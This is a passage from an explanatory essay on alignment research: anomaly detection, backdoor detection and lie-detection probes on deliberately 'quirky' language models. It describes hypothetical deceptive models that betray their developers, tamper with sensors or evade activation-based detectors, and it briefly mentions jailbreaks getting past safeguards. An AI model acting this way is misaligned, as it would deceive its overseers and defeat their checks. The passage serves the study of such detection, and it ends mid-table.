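The estimator itself needs no human concepts. Its cumulants don't stand for anything a person would recognise, and its advice can be any string of bits that improves the estimate. As with heuristic explanations, human concepts are needed to define a catastrophe.

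Defining the catastrophe was easy in ARC's experiments, because it was a particular token or a number above 3. In the SmartVault, the owner could define it as footage in which the diamond is missing. Training against the estimate would then make such footage very rare, but a system that tampers with the camera would pass. If she defines it as the loss of the diamond itself, somebody has to identify which part of the system's computation represents the diamond, which is the translation that ELK research was trying to find. Even a perfect estimator would not solve this problem. Developers also have to choose the inputs, and the estimate may not cover the documents that a model will read in 2032 if developers can't imagine anything like them.

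This approach gives up a lot of tractability. ARC's published methods beat sampling only on random networks that are wide and fairly shallow, whereas the models people use are trained, deep and much more complicated than MLPs. Each new architecture has so far needed its own mathematics.

The matching sampling principle makes the work easier to divide and check. ARC can ask one mathematician to study transformers and another to study a model from physics, and each can tell whether a new estimator beats sampling on the same computation. ARC could not have run this kind of test on its earlier, more philosophical questions about what counts as an explanation. It now hopes that language models can make progress too, because they are good at improving a well-defined score. But the score covers only the base case, and ARC has not yet found an equally clear test for the steps that involve learned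 structure or human goals.

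## Flagging outputs produced by an unusual mechanism

In the SmartVault, defining a catastrophe as the loss of the diamond brings back the problem of translating "diamond" into the predictor's terms. In 2022 Christiano, working with Mark Xu, proposed a way around this. People would collect cases in which they are sure the diamond was safe, and an algorithm would work out why the camera shows a diamond in those cases. If a new plan led to the same picture for a different reason, the algorithm would raise an alarm. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

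### The normal reason

A steady picture of a diamond is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels, consistent between camera angles and from frame to frame. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) asks why a predictor would forecast such a pattern. One answer is that developers trained it to match reality, but since the finished weights determine what the predictor does, there should also be an explanation in terms of weights and inputs alone. A simple predictor might treat diamonds as basic objects that stay put. One that simulates physics might forecast a steady picture because light keeps bouncing off atoms that hold their arrangement. In either case, ARC wants a heuristic explanation of the forecast.

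Suppose that under a new plan, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The forecast picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies, because the atoms in front of the camera didn't hold their arrangement. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The picture is normally stable because a diamond's structure withstands small disturbances, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. The explanation also fails if the thief hacks the camera, since the picture then doesn't come from light that bounced off the diamond. ARC suggests that if an action left the whole explanation intact, we could define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

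Nobody has to describe fakes or hacked cameras in advance or supply labelled examples of them, which is a large advantage over training a reporter.

The method also differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. Xu explained the difference to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, using the example of a factory that rejects any widget whose measurements are far from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to a model's reasoning. If a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the input is unusual but the algorithm isn't, so the method shouldn't flag it. Conversely, an ordinary-looking input can trigger an unusual process.

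Xu's example of the second situation is a model that checks the date before every action and plans to kill everyone from day 50 onwards. Its developers train it up to day 40 and see only good behaviour. Any explanation of that behaviour has to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the explanation no longer holds, and the detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do. The developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC notes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown would itself be catastrophic, or if people can't judge the case even after the alarm.

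A small example in Conway's Game of Life shows how the test might run. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this a hundred times as often. They train a model to reproduce the readings, and it does so by simulating the whole grid.

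An algorithm then searches for an argument that predicts the extra coincidences. One crude argument is that gliders sometimes form by chance and sometimes meet no obstacle between A and B. It predicts a rate of 0.004%, a little under half the true rate. For each new coincidence, the algorithm checks whether a glider formed and met no obstacle in the simulation, which doesn't require the scientists to know that a glider is made of cells. If both happened, a single glider caused the readings. If not, something else did, such as two separate gliders that happened to arrive at the right moments.

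### Two mechanisms that look the same

The glider check is easy because the simulation contains the grid. The plan works in general only if an efficient algorithm can always tell which of two clearly different mechanisms produced an output that both can produce. The best candidate counterexample in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from tests for prime numbers.

The Fermat test picks a number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes. For example, 7 passes with a = 2 because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. Most other numbers fail quickly, as 15 does, since 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. A number with no repeated prime factor passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. A prime meets this condition because its only prime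 factor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Non-primes that pass for every a are called *Carmichael numbers*.

Suppose people know only the Fermat test, invent the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass it, and ask an AI system for a large prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the system may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, if we ask for plans that lead to camera images of smiling people, we may get plans that hack the cameras.

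Better tests exist, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which looks for numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, the only such numbers below n are 1 and n − 1. With n = 561 and a = 2, the test finds 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 isn't prime. ARC worries that training might discover the Fermat test and never discover a better one. Mathematicians were in that position until the 1970s. The better tests are more complicated, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one.

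ARC knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart. It took limited comfort from this, because few people can even look for an example without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms". The claim that distinct mechanisms can always be efficiently told apart covers all circuits, so it would also have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and much else. It is therefore unlikely to be true just because that would be convenient. The post's author guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

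If the claim is false, other approaches to alignment face serious problems too. Rewarding honest answers doesn't help if training can't find an algorithm that distinguishes honest pictures from faked ones, and interpretability can't reveal a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw. The AI system itself might not "know" whether it was protecting people or deceiving them. ARC suggested three fallbacks. Developers could make sensors so hard to corrupt that doing the task is easier. They could make sensors hard enough to corrupt that it wouldn't happen by accident, and then look for signs that the system is trying to do it. Or they could define what it means for a system to know what it is doing, and check that theirs does. ARC found relying on sensors alone frightening, because the most capable systems would in effect be motivated to tamper with the sensors, and only the balance of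 physical power would stop them.

### Backdoors

Backdoor detection is a simpler version of the problem that researchers can study without defining "mechanism". A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. Researchers can put one into even a tiny model and easily check whether a detector catches it. A deceptively aligned model resembles a model with a backdoor because it acts cooperatively except on rare inputs that indicate training is over.

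*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know the class of functions being used, such as decision trees below a certain size, and every function returns 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance draws one input x* from the distribution, which becomes the trigger.
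3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, but does differ at x*.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. She sees the full description of the function.

The attacker can't choose the trigger x*, and has to commit to f before seeing it. Otherwise he could start with a function that already has a backdoor at x* and remove it to make f*. For example, if the class consists of functions that return 1 on a single input, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at a random input, and an input on which it returns 0, whether she was given f or f*. She could do no better than guess.

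| Defender | Functions | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Any class | Wins almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d | None |
| Polynomial time | Any class that can be learned efficiently from examples | Wins almost always | ε is small enough |
| Polynomial time | All circuits of polynomial size | Does no better than guessing, up to a negligible margin | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
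| Time to run the function once | Decision trees of polynomial size | Wins almost always | Inputs are uniformly random, ε is small enough |

Here d is the class's *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label with every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. It measures how flexible the class is.

The defenders in the first two rows run the function they received on random inputs, learn a new function from the results, and check whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. If f and f* differ on one input in a million, a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss the difference, so the new function will behave like f. The defenders repeat this procedure and take a majority vote.

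In the third row, the attacker uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. He alters the key so that it no longer works at x*, writes the wrong answer for x* into the program, and obfuscates the program. A detector exists in principle, since a program could compare every input with x*. But the defender can't find this detector, and can't recognise x* even when she sees it. ARC's hope of watching a network during training applies here, because a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger.

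The decision-tree defence comes closest to Christiano's original plan. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million ends up 30 or more steps deep. For f* to differ from f at x* and almost nowhere else, x* must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. A random trigger is unlikely to reach one in f, so the deep leaf is probably in f*. The defender therefore raises an alarm when an input reaches an unusually deep leaf. She doesn't need any samples, because she checks the path the input took through the tree.

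This doesn't extend easily even to formulas made of AND and OR. Looking for gates that receive an unlikely combination of inputs doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a harmless one on a single input, although each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the results are only as useful as the analogy is strong. The analogy is weakest on the trigger, which is random in the backdoor setting but arises from the training data and architecture in a deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider the learning-based defences unsatisfying, since if training produced a deceptive model once, learning a new model from its outputs may produce another. They expect a defence that recognises the mechanism to carry over better to deceptive alignment,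 but they had few examples. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, though it might well produce a network that is hard to interpret in a looser sense.

### Harmless novelty

An alarm is useful only if unusual mechanisms are usually bad, and ARC saw from the beginning that they might not be. A diamond can appear on camera for several reasons, and a few of the reference cases may contain unnoticed tampering. ARC's rule is to choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of reference cases with bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the reference cases might then be the full set of good reasons. For a new plan, the detector searches for such a set that fails to explain the picture, and raises an alarm if it finds one.

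With ε = 1% and invented figures, the outcome depends heavily on the reference cases.

| Why the diamond appears | Share, vault with some thefts attempted | Result | Share, vault with almost none | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No alarm | 99.8% | No alarm |
| The AI stops a thief | 4.9% | No alarm | 0.1% | Alarm |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Alarm | 0.1% | Alarm |

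In the first vault, an explanation that leaves out the AI's defences covers only 95.1% of the cases, so the detector must count those defences as normal. In the second vault, the explanation can leave them out, so the detector flags a clever defence as unusual, just as it would a hacked camera.

Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi thinks false alarms would be constant. His *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a thief who sends in a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi can't see how to define "the usual reason" so that it includes this defence but excludes tampering. He expects false alarms even when a thief brings a slightly different drill. He says his colleagues agreed about the nanobots but thought only outlandish events would cause trouble. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything, because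 nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

Xu told Filan that false alarms should be rare if new cases come from the same distribution as the reference cases. With a million clean samples, a mechanism that has never appeared should turn up only about once in a million cases, and developers can reduce the rate further by collecting more samples. Novel situations are harder. Filan asked what would happen if the devil appeared and the AI had to beat him at chess to keep the diamond, when all its previous plans had involved building walls. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. He said ARC wants the diamond to be in the vault for any reason, but wants it to appear on camera for the normal reason.

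A glider can also have an unusual origin, such as a *glider gun*, a pattern that sends out one glider after another. These gliders are real, but the original explanation had gliders forming by chance, so the detector would raise an alarm. To identify a glider regardless of its origin, the scientists can use the fact that it sets off both sensors. ARC proposes doing the same for the diamond with a camera and a scale.

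Suppose the diamond is there in half of the reference cases. Each sensor then reports a diamond 50% of the time, and if the sensors were independent, both would do so 25% of the time. Instead, both do so 50% of the time, because the diamond causes both readings. Any good explanation of the reference cases must include this common cause. For a new plan, the detector looks for an explanation that accounts for the agreement in the reference cases and for each new reading separately, but not for the agreement between the two new readings. If somebody has hacked both sensors, such an explanation exists, because the hacks are separate causes. If the AI has kept the diamond safe in an unusual way, such as by beating the devil at chess, no such explanation exists, because the diamond still causes both readings. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations work, and Xu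 said the main risk was that the distinction between "any reason" and "the normal reason" might not make sense.

A related idea is that partial tampering is often detectable. If we remove half the actions from an honest plan, the diamond may disappear, but the camera and the scale will still agree. If we remove half the actions from a plan to hack them, one sensor may report a diamond while the other doesn't. Matolcsi calls this clever and supports experiments that disturb a model's plans or internal state and observe the results, but he doubts that it solves ARC's problem. Checking every subset of actions takes exponential time, although he thinks an efficient search could probably avoid this. A plan to hire somebody to hack both sensors is hard to split into parts that hack only one. And if a thief attacks the sensors while the AI defends them, removing half of an honest defence also makes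 the sensors disagree, so the AI appears to be tampering. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

He also couldn't see why heuristic explanations would be a good tool for this. Perhaps the detector should remove parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. But an honest defence depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he didn't know whether the sensors would still agree if the detector removed such a fact.

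### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi raises a different objection about deceptive models. A model that seeks power may behave well in training because that helps it gain power later, and betray its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the betrayal would not be flagged, but a narrow definition brings back the false alarms. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case the reference cases already contain bad behaviour.

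Xu's day-50 model suggests a partial answer to the objection about betrayal. The model's goal doesn't change, but a check that always gave the same result in training now gives a different one, and a detailed enough explanation would include that check. However, many harmless facts are also constant in training, so this answer makes the problem of false alarms worse. Xu gave the example of a model that has only seen dates before 2024.

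ARC often worked on an easier case, *safe distillation*, where it is clear what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model that they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. The detector must flag when the fast model is about to give a different answer, without taking longer than the fast model. Matolcsi accepts that this could be possible in principle, since the fast model presumably contains most of the information needed to predict the slow one. But, as with the catastrophe detector, he doesn't see how to use the slow model to find that information. For example, a strong chess network often picks the same move as a search of every possible game, but he can't imagine matching parts of the network with parts of the search. ARC regarded safe distillation as a necessary step, so his pessimism about it is a reason to doubt the whole plan.

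By 2026, theoretical work on anomaly detection had mostly stopped. Winer, writing on the Alignment Research Center's blog, reports that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. He can't say how it would work, and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they are focusing on why models perform well in training. If the idea did work, Winer thinks it would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still lists using explanations to detect misalignment as one of his goals.

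### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

The method relies on someone being confident that nearly all the reference cases are free of tampering, and choosing ε accordingly. This judgement is much easier than defining tampering, and people can make it while the systems involved are still weak. But to avoid false alarms, the cases should include as many kinds of honest defence as possible, and some of those defences will come from systems capable enough to fool the people checking them. Matolcsi suspects that it is impossible to collect a set of cases that is both diverse and clean enough.

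People also choose which regularity to explain. A camera alone can't separate the diamond's safety from everything that led to it, and a camera and a scale can do so only if nothing but the diamond normally affects both. Even then, the method detects a change in mechanism, which may not be the change people care about. The owner might not mind a replacement that matched her diamond atom for atom, but the detector would flag it as a theft.

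The plan keeps the difficulty of finding heuristic explanations and adds the problem of deciding whether an explanation covers a particular case. Its advantage is that people can make progress on practical versions without the theory. In 2022, ARC thought that existing models posed hard problems of anomaly detection but no hard cases of ELK. It suggested testing methods on stories in which a character gets a fact wrong. The method would have to tell whether the error reflects a gap in the language model's knowledge or its prediction that the character wouldn't know the answer. A detector that passes this test may still fail on a system that is trying to evade it, which is the situation the worst-case programme was meant to cover.

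## Experiments on language models trained to give false answers

To test a method for finding out what a model knows, researchers need a model that knows the correct answer but gives a different one, and they need to know the correct answer themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in a question and make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob".

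| Task | The question | What Bob checks instead |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the region's largest city? |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? |
| Population | Do more than 30,000 people live there? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Science | Is this answer right? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |
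| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? |
| Inference | Does one sentence imply another or contradict it? | Does the second sentence contain a word like "not" or "never"? |
| Authors | Did this person write this book? | Is the first name right? |
| Five kinds of arithmetic | Is this result right? | Is it the right result with its first digit raised by one? |

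Bob thinks that 31 + 45 = 86. He is often right by accident, for example when a region's capital is also its largest city, so a method can't succeed just by reversing his answers.

### Probes trained on easy questions

Each linear probe in this experiment scores how likely a statement is to be true by adding up the numbers in a single layer of the network with learned weights. Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in them, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. The easy questions stand for those that people can label, and the hard ones for those where people can't check the model or the probe.

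Alice's answers are correct, so a probe can do well in training by learning either what is true or what the model is about to say. Both fit the training data, as did ARC's direct translator and human simulator. They differ on Bob's questions, where the model is trained to give false answers.

The researchers scored the probes by *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. They then compared each probe with a floor (a probe trained to predict Bob's answers) and a ceiling (a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts):

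share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best type of probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. It recovered 89% when it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions. Results varied by task, from 40% on the science questions to 92% on hemispheres and sentiment. The figures for capitals and authors mean little because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes.

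Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some in the later layers tracked what the model was going to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as in the best layer, judging only by the kind of question it was trained on. This rule is fair because applying it doesn't require seeing Bob's mistakes.

The researchers also tried two methods that need almost no labels. These look for a direction in the network along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Both recovered 54% when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but training on all the questions reduced this to 15% and 36%, even though the ability to train on hard questions that nobody can label should in theory be an advantage. When the researchers varied the wording of the questions given to one model, the share these methods recovered fell to about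 zero, while the share recovered by the best supervised probe barely changed.

### Detecting Bob without examples of Bob

A detector of unusual mechanisms only has to detect when the model isn't working in its usual way, so it doesn't have to find the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any question whose scores were far from the usual pattern. This method is a statistical substitute for ARC's proposal, which would rely on an explanation of the normal mechanism. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

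That result may have been too easy to get, because every normal example contained the name "Alice" and a detector could do well by checking for that name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the experiment with 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for mistakes. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions containing four of the names that call for correct answers, then were tested on hard questions containing twelve other names of each kind. This made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on many of them.

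Johnston and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had also taken part in the 2023 study. The team used two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many kinds of evidence about what happens inside them:

- the raw activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network
- estimates of how much the answer would change if some part of the network behaved differently
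- estimates of how far such changes could mislead a probe
- features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components that are rarely active
- how easily the model changed its answer when the question suggested a different one

Most of the scoring rules measured distance from the normal examples. One used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much each number usually varies and how the numbers vary together. Another measured how isolated a point was compared with its neighbours. "Offline" detectors could also study the unlabelled test questions, which is like improving a detector after problems have started. "Online" detectors had to catch Bob the first time he appeared.

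The best offline detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. The best online detectors averaged 0.85 and 0.76. Scores differed widely between tasks.

| Task | Mistral, mean AUROC | Llama, mean AUROC | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Mistral hardly learned the quirk in modular addition |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | Alice's easy answers were all "true", her hard ones all "false" |
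| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | Llama did not learn the quirk |
| Inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | Llama may not have learned the quirk |
| Science | 0.52 | 0.42 | Nearly all answers switched from "true" to "false"; Llama did not learn the quirk |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | None |

Some of the failures therefore don't count against the detectors, since they can't find a quirk that isn't there. But both models clearly learned Bob's way of judging reviews, and the average detector did no better than guessing on either. An offline detector reached 0.98 on Mistral's reviews, but the same method reached only 0.79 on Llama's. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. Trying more activation-based detectors may not help much, because they mostly succeeded and failed together, with correlations between their scores as high as 0.99.

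Most detectors were also about as good at flagging Bob when he and Alice gave the same answer as when they disagreed. On modular addition they even flagged Bob in Mistral, whose answers hardly depended on the name. The detectors seem to pick up which character the model is playing rather than whether its answer is false. In one way this is what anomaly detection should do, since a right answer for the wrong reason is still an anomaly. But these results don't show whether the detectors would catch a model that goes wrong without taking on a different character.

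### Fake diamonds in Python

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based a benchmark more directly on the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It uses thousands of short Python programs in which a "vault" is a list that contains a diamond. A robber and a protector each change the program, and three measurements then check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to report a diamond regardless.

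A model learns to predict the measurements. It trains on a *trusted* set of simple programs, in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* set, in which they sometimes all indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. These *fake positives* make up 10% of the untrusted programs used for training. The task is to score real positives higher than fake ones without any labelled examples of fakes.

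The most successful technique uses the fact that tampering often fails. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably gone wrong, and a probe can learn what the model's internal state looks like in such cases. The probe can then check for the same signs in programs where all the measurements agree. ARC had similarly suggested that incomplete tampering makes sensors disagree.

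The benchmark includes three other datasets. In one, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive the auditor instead. In another, the measurements are whether a rewritten text has certain properties, which several different instructions could have produced. In the last, the measurements are the results of tests on code that may be wrong even if it passes them all.

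Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamonds dataset, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. Looking for failed tampering worked best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and gave a smaller improvement on the texts. Nothing beat the baselines on the code. The technique mainly assumes that failed tampering leaves strong evidence behind, and Roger and colleagues point out that this is false for the text and code datasets, where the technique did worst. The measurements in these two datasets were also hard for models to predict, which may explain part of the difference.

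### Stress tests from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers tested whether such methods find the truth or something correlated with it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were accurate.

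Canavan and colleagues also tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were at least 99% safe, as is normal when looking for rare failures. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. They warn that such methods could fail without anyone noticing, because people would use them precisely where they have no labels to check the results against.

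Role-play also confounds tests of lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested initially had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but the instructions that set up the character were enough to reveal which answers were false. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same instructions.

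| Probe | Instructions differ | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model "Did you lie?" and reads its state | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on statements made under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Trained on about 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

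A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank falsehoods above truths. In the last test, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". The older probes had evidently learned to detect obedience, which goes with honesty in most training data. The new probe did better because its training data included cases where the model had to break an instruction to be truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain. On a different model, one older probe passed all three of their tests for such confusions but still scored 0.17 when the instructions were the same.

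### One bad output in ten thousand

These scores would look much less impressive for a detector in real use. AUROC compares one good output with one bad one, so it doesn't depend on how rare bad outputs are, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, 100 of them bad, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.95, like the best ones from 2023. If the scores of the good and bad outputs each follow a bell curve of the same width, the centres of the two curves are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The developers can choose how suspicious an output has to be before it triggers an alarm.

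| Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 49,995 | 1 in 670 |
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 22 | 1,000 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 1 in 13 |

Real detectors may not follow this smooth curve. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) caught 11% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of that family when it flagged 7.6%. At the second setting, our developers would catch all 100 bad outputs, along with about 76,000 false alarms. At a slightly stricter setting, they would miss most of the bad outputs, and they would have to choose the setting before seeing any.

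The detector's usefulness depends on what happens after an alarm. Developers filtering training data can discard the 1% it flags. Developers who want to find out whether the model ever misbehaves can check 10,000 flagged outputs and should find about 50 bad ones, whereas 10,000 random outputs would probably contain only one. But if a single bad output could be a catastrophe, a detector that misses half of them gives little protection. Johnston and colleagues likewise thought their detectors might be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests.

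### What success would show

Mallen and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the true answer from a model's internal representations even when the model gave a false answer in Bob's contexts. Before running their experiments, they had considered the possibility that a model represents the truth only when it is playing a truthful character, which would leave a probe nothing to find in those contexts. The results are good evidence that these models don't work this way.

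The hidden facts in these experiments were ones people already have words for, such as whether a city is a capital. The models had learned about capitals from human writing before anyone trained them to answer as Bob, and the fine-tuning changed them as little as possible. When the researchers retrained all of a model's weights, the best probe recovered 69% instead of 76%, which is weak evidence that deeper changes make the original knowledge harder to recover. The experiments cover the grade of ontology mismatch in which the concept exists inside the model and has to be found. They provide little evidence about models in which the translation into human concepts is very long, or in which there is nothing to translate.

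*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test that shows how much these methods can depend on shared concepts. The researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then asked a model to choose the better of two poems without telling it this rule. As they expected, their method, which uses no human labels, did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method would presumably do just as badly if an AI system's nearest concept to "safe" were equally far from ours.

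The quirks were also planted, so researchers could choose when they appeared and check that they did. But planted behaviours don't always show clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models with documented hidden behaviours, and only seven showed them clearly enough to be useful for testing. Planted secrets can also be easy to extract. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and could recover the word without looking inside the model.

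A deceptive model might have no equivalent of Alice. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that always uses the same untruthful mechanism, which gives correct answers wherever people can check and false ones elsewhere. A probe trained on the checkable answers might then learn that mechanism instead of the truth. Models can also evade detectors that read their internal activations, so a detector that scores well on a model that isn't trying to hide anything may fail on one that is.

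A probe's failures are better evidence about hard cases than its successes. If a probe mistakes obedience for honesty in a model that shares our concepts, there is little reason to trust it in a model that doesn't. This counts against using today's probes in place of the explanations in ARC's proposal, which nobody can yet produce, but not against the proposal itself.

### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

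These experiments assume shared concepts, and their methods do not try to avoid that assumption. People choose the questions, label the easy ones and decide what counts as true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant disagreed with the accepted answer, to test only knowledge the model demonstrably had. The anomaly detectors need no labelled examples of Bob, but people still have to pick a set of examples on which they trust the model.

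These experiments are easy to do because the models are small, the data are mostly public, and anyone can compare two detectors on the same task. That is why they have produced more definite results in three years than the theory has. But they test only the easier problem. Extending them to the worst case would be hard because scoring a method requires someone who knows the right answer. Researchers can partly get around this by letting a method use labels from non-experts and scoring it with experts' answers. They still can't score it on facts that no human can state, which are the facts for which ARC wanted a worst-case method.

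## Proving safety against a formal specification

Every method described so far depends on something inside the AI model, such as its activations, its weights or an explanation of what they do. *Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals that doesn't. An AI system, however it works, proposes an action, and a separate program allows the action only if it meets a mathematical definition of safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that powerful AI should have to meet strict safety standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone can't show that it does. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got past its safeguards within a day.

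### Three parts and a guarantee

The proposals share three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* is a formal statement, in the world model's terms, of which outcomes count as acceptable. A *verifier* works out whether the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. Together they produce a guarantee of this form:

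In world model M, a system that follows policy π violates specification S with probability at most p.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A verifier can also check one action at a time, just before the system takes it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, using conservative approximations where it can't be exact.

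They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
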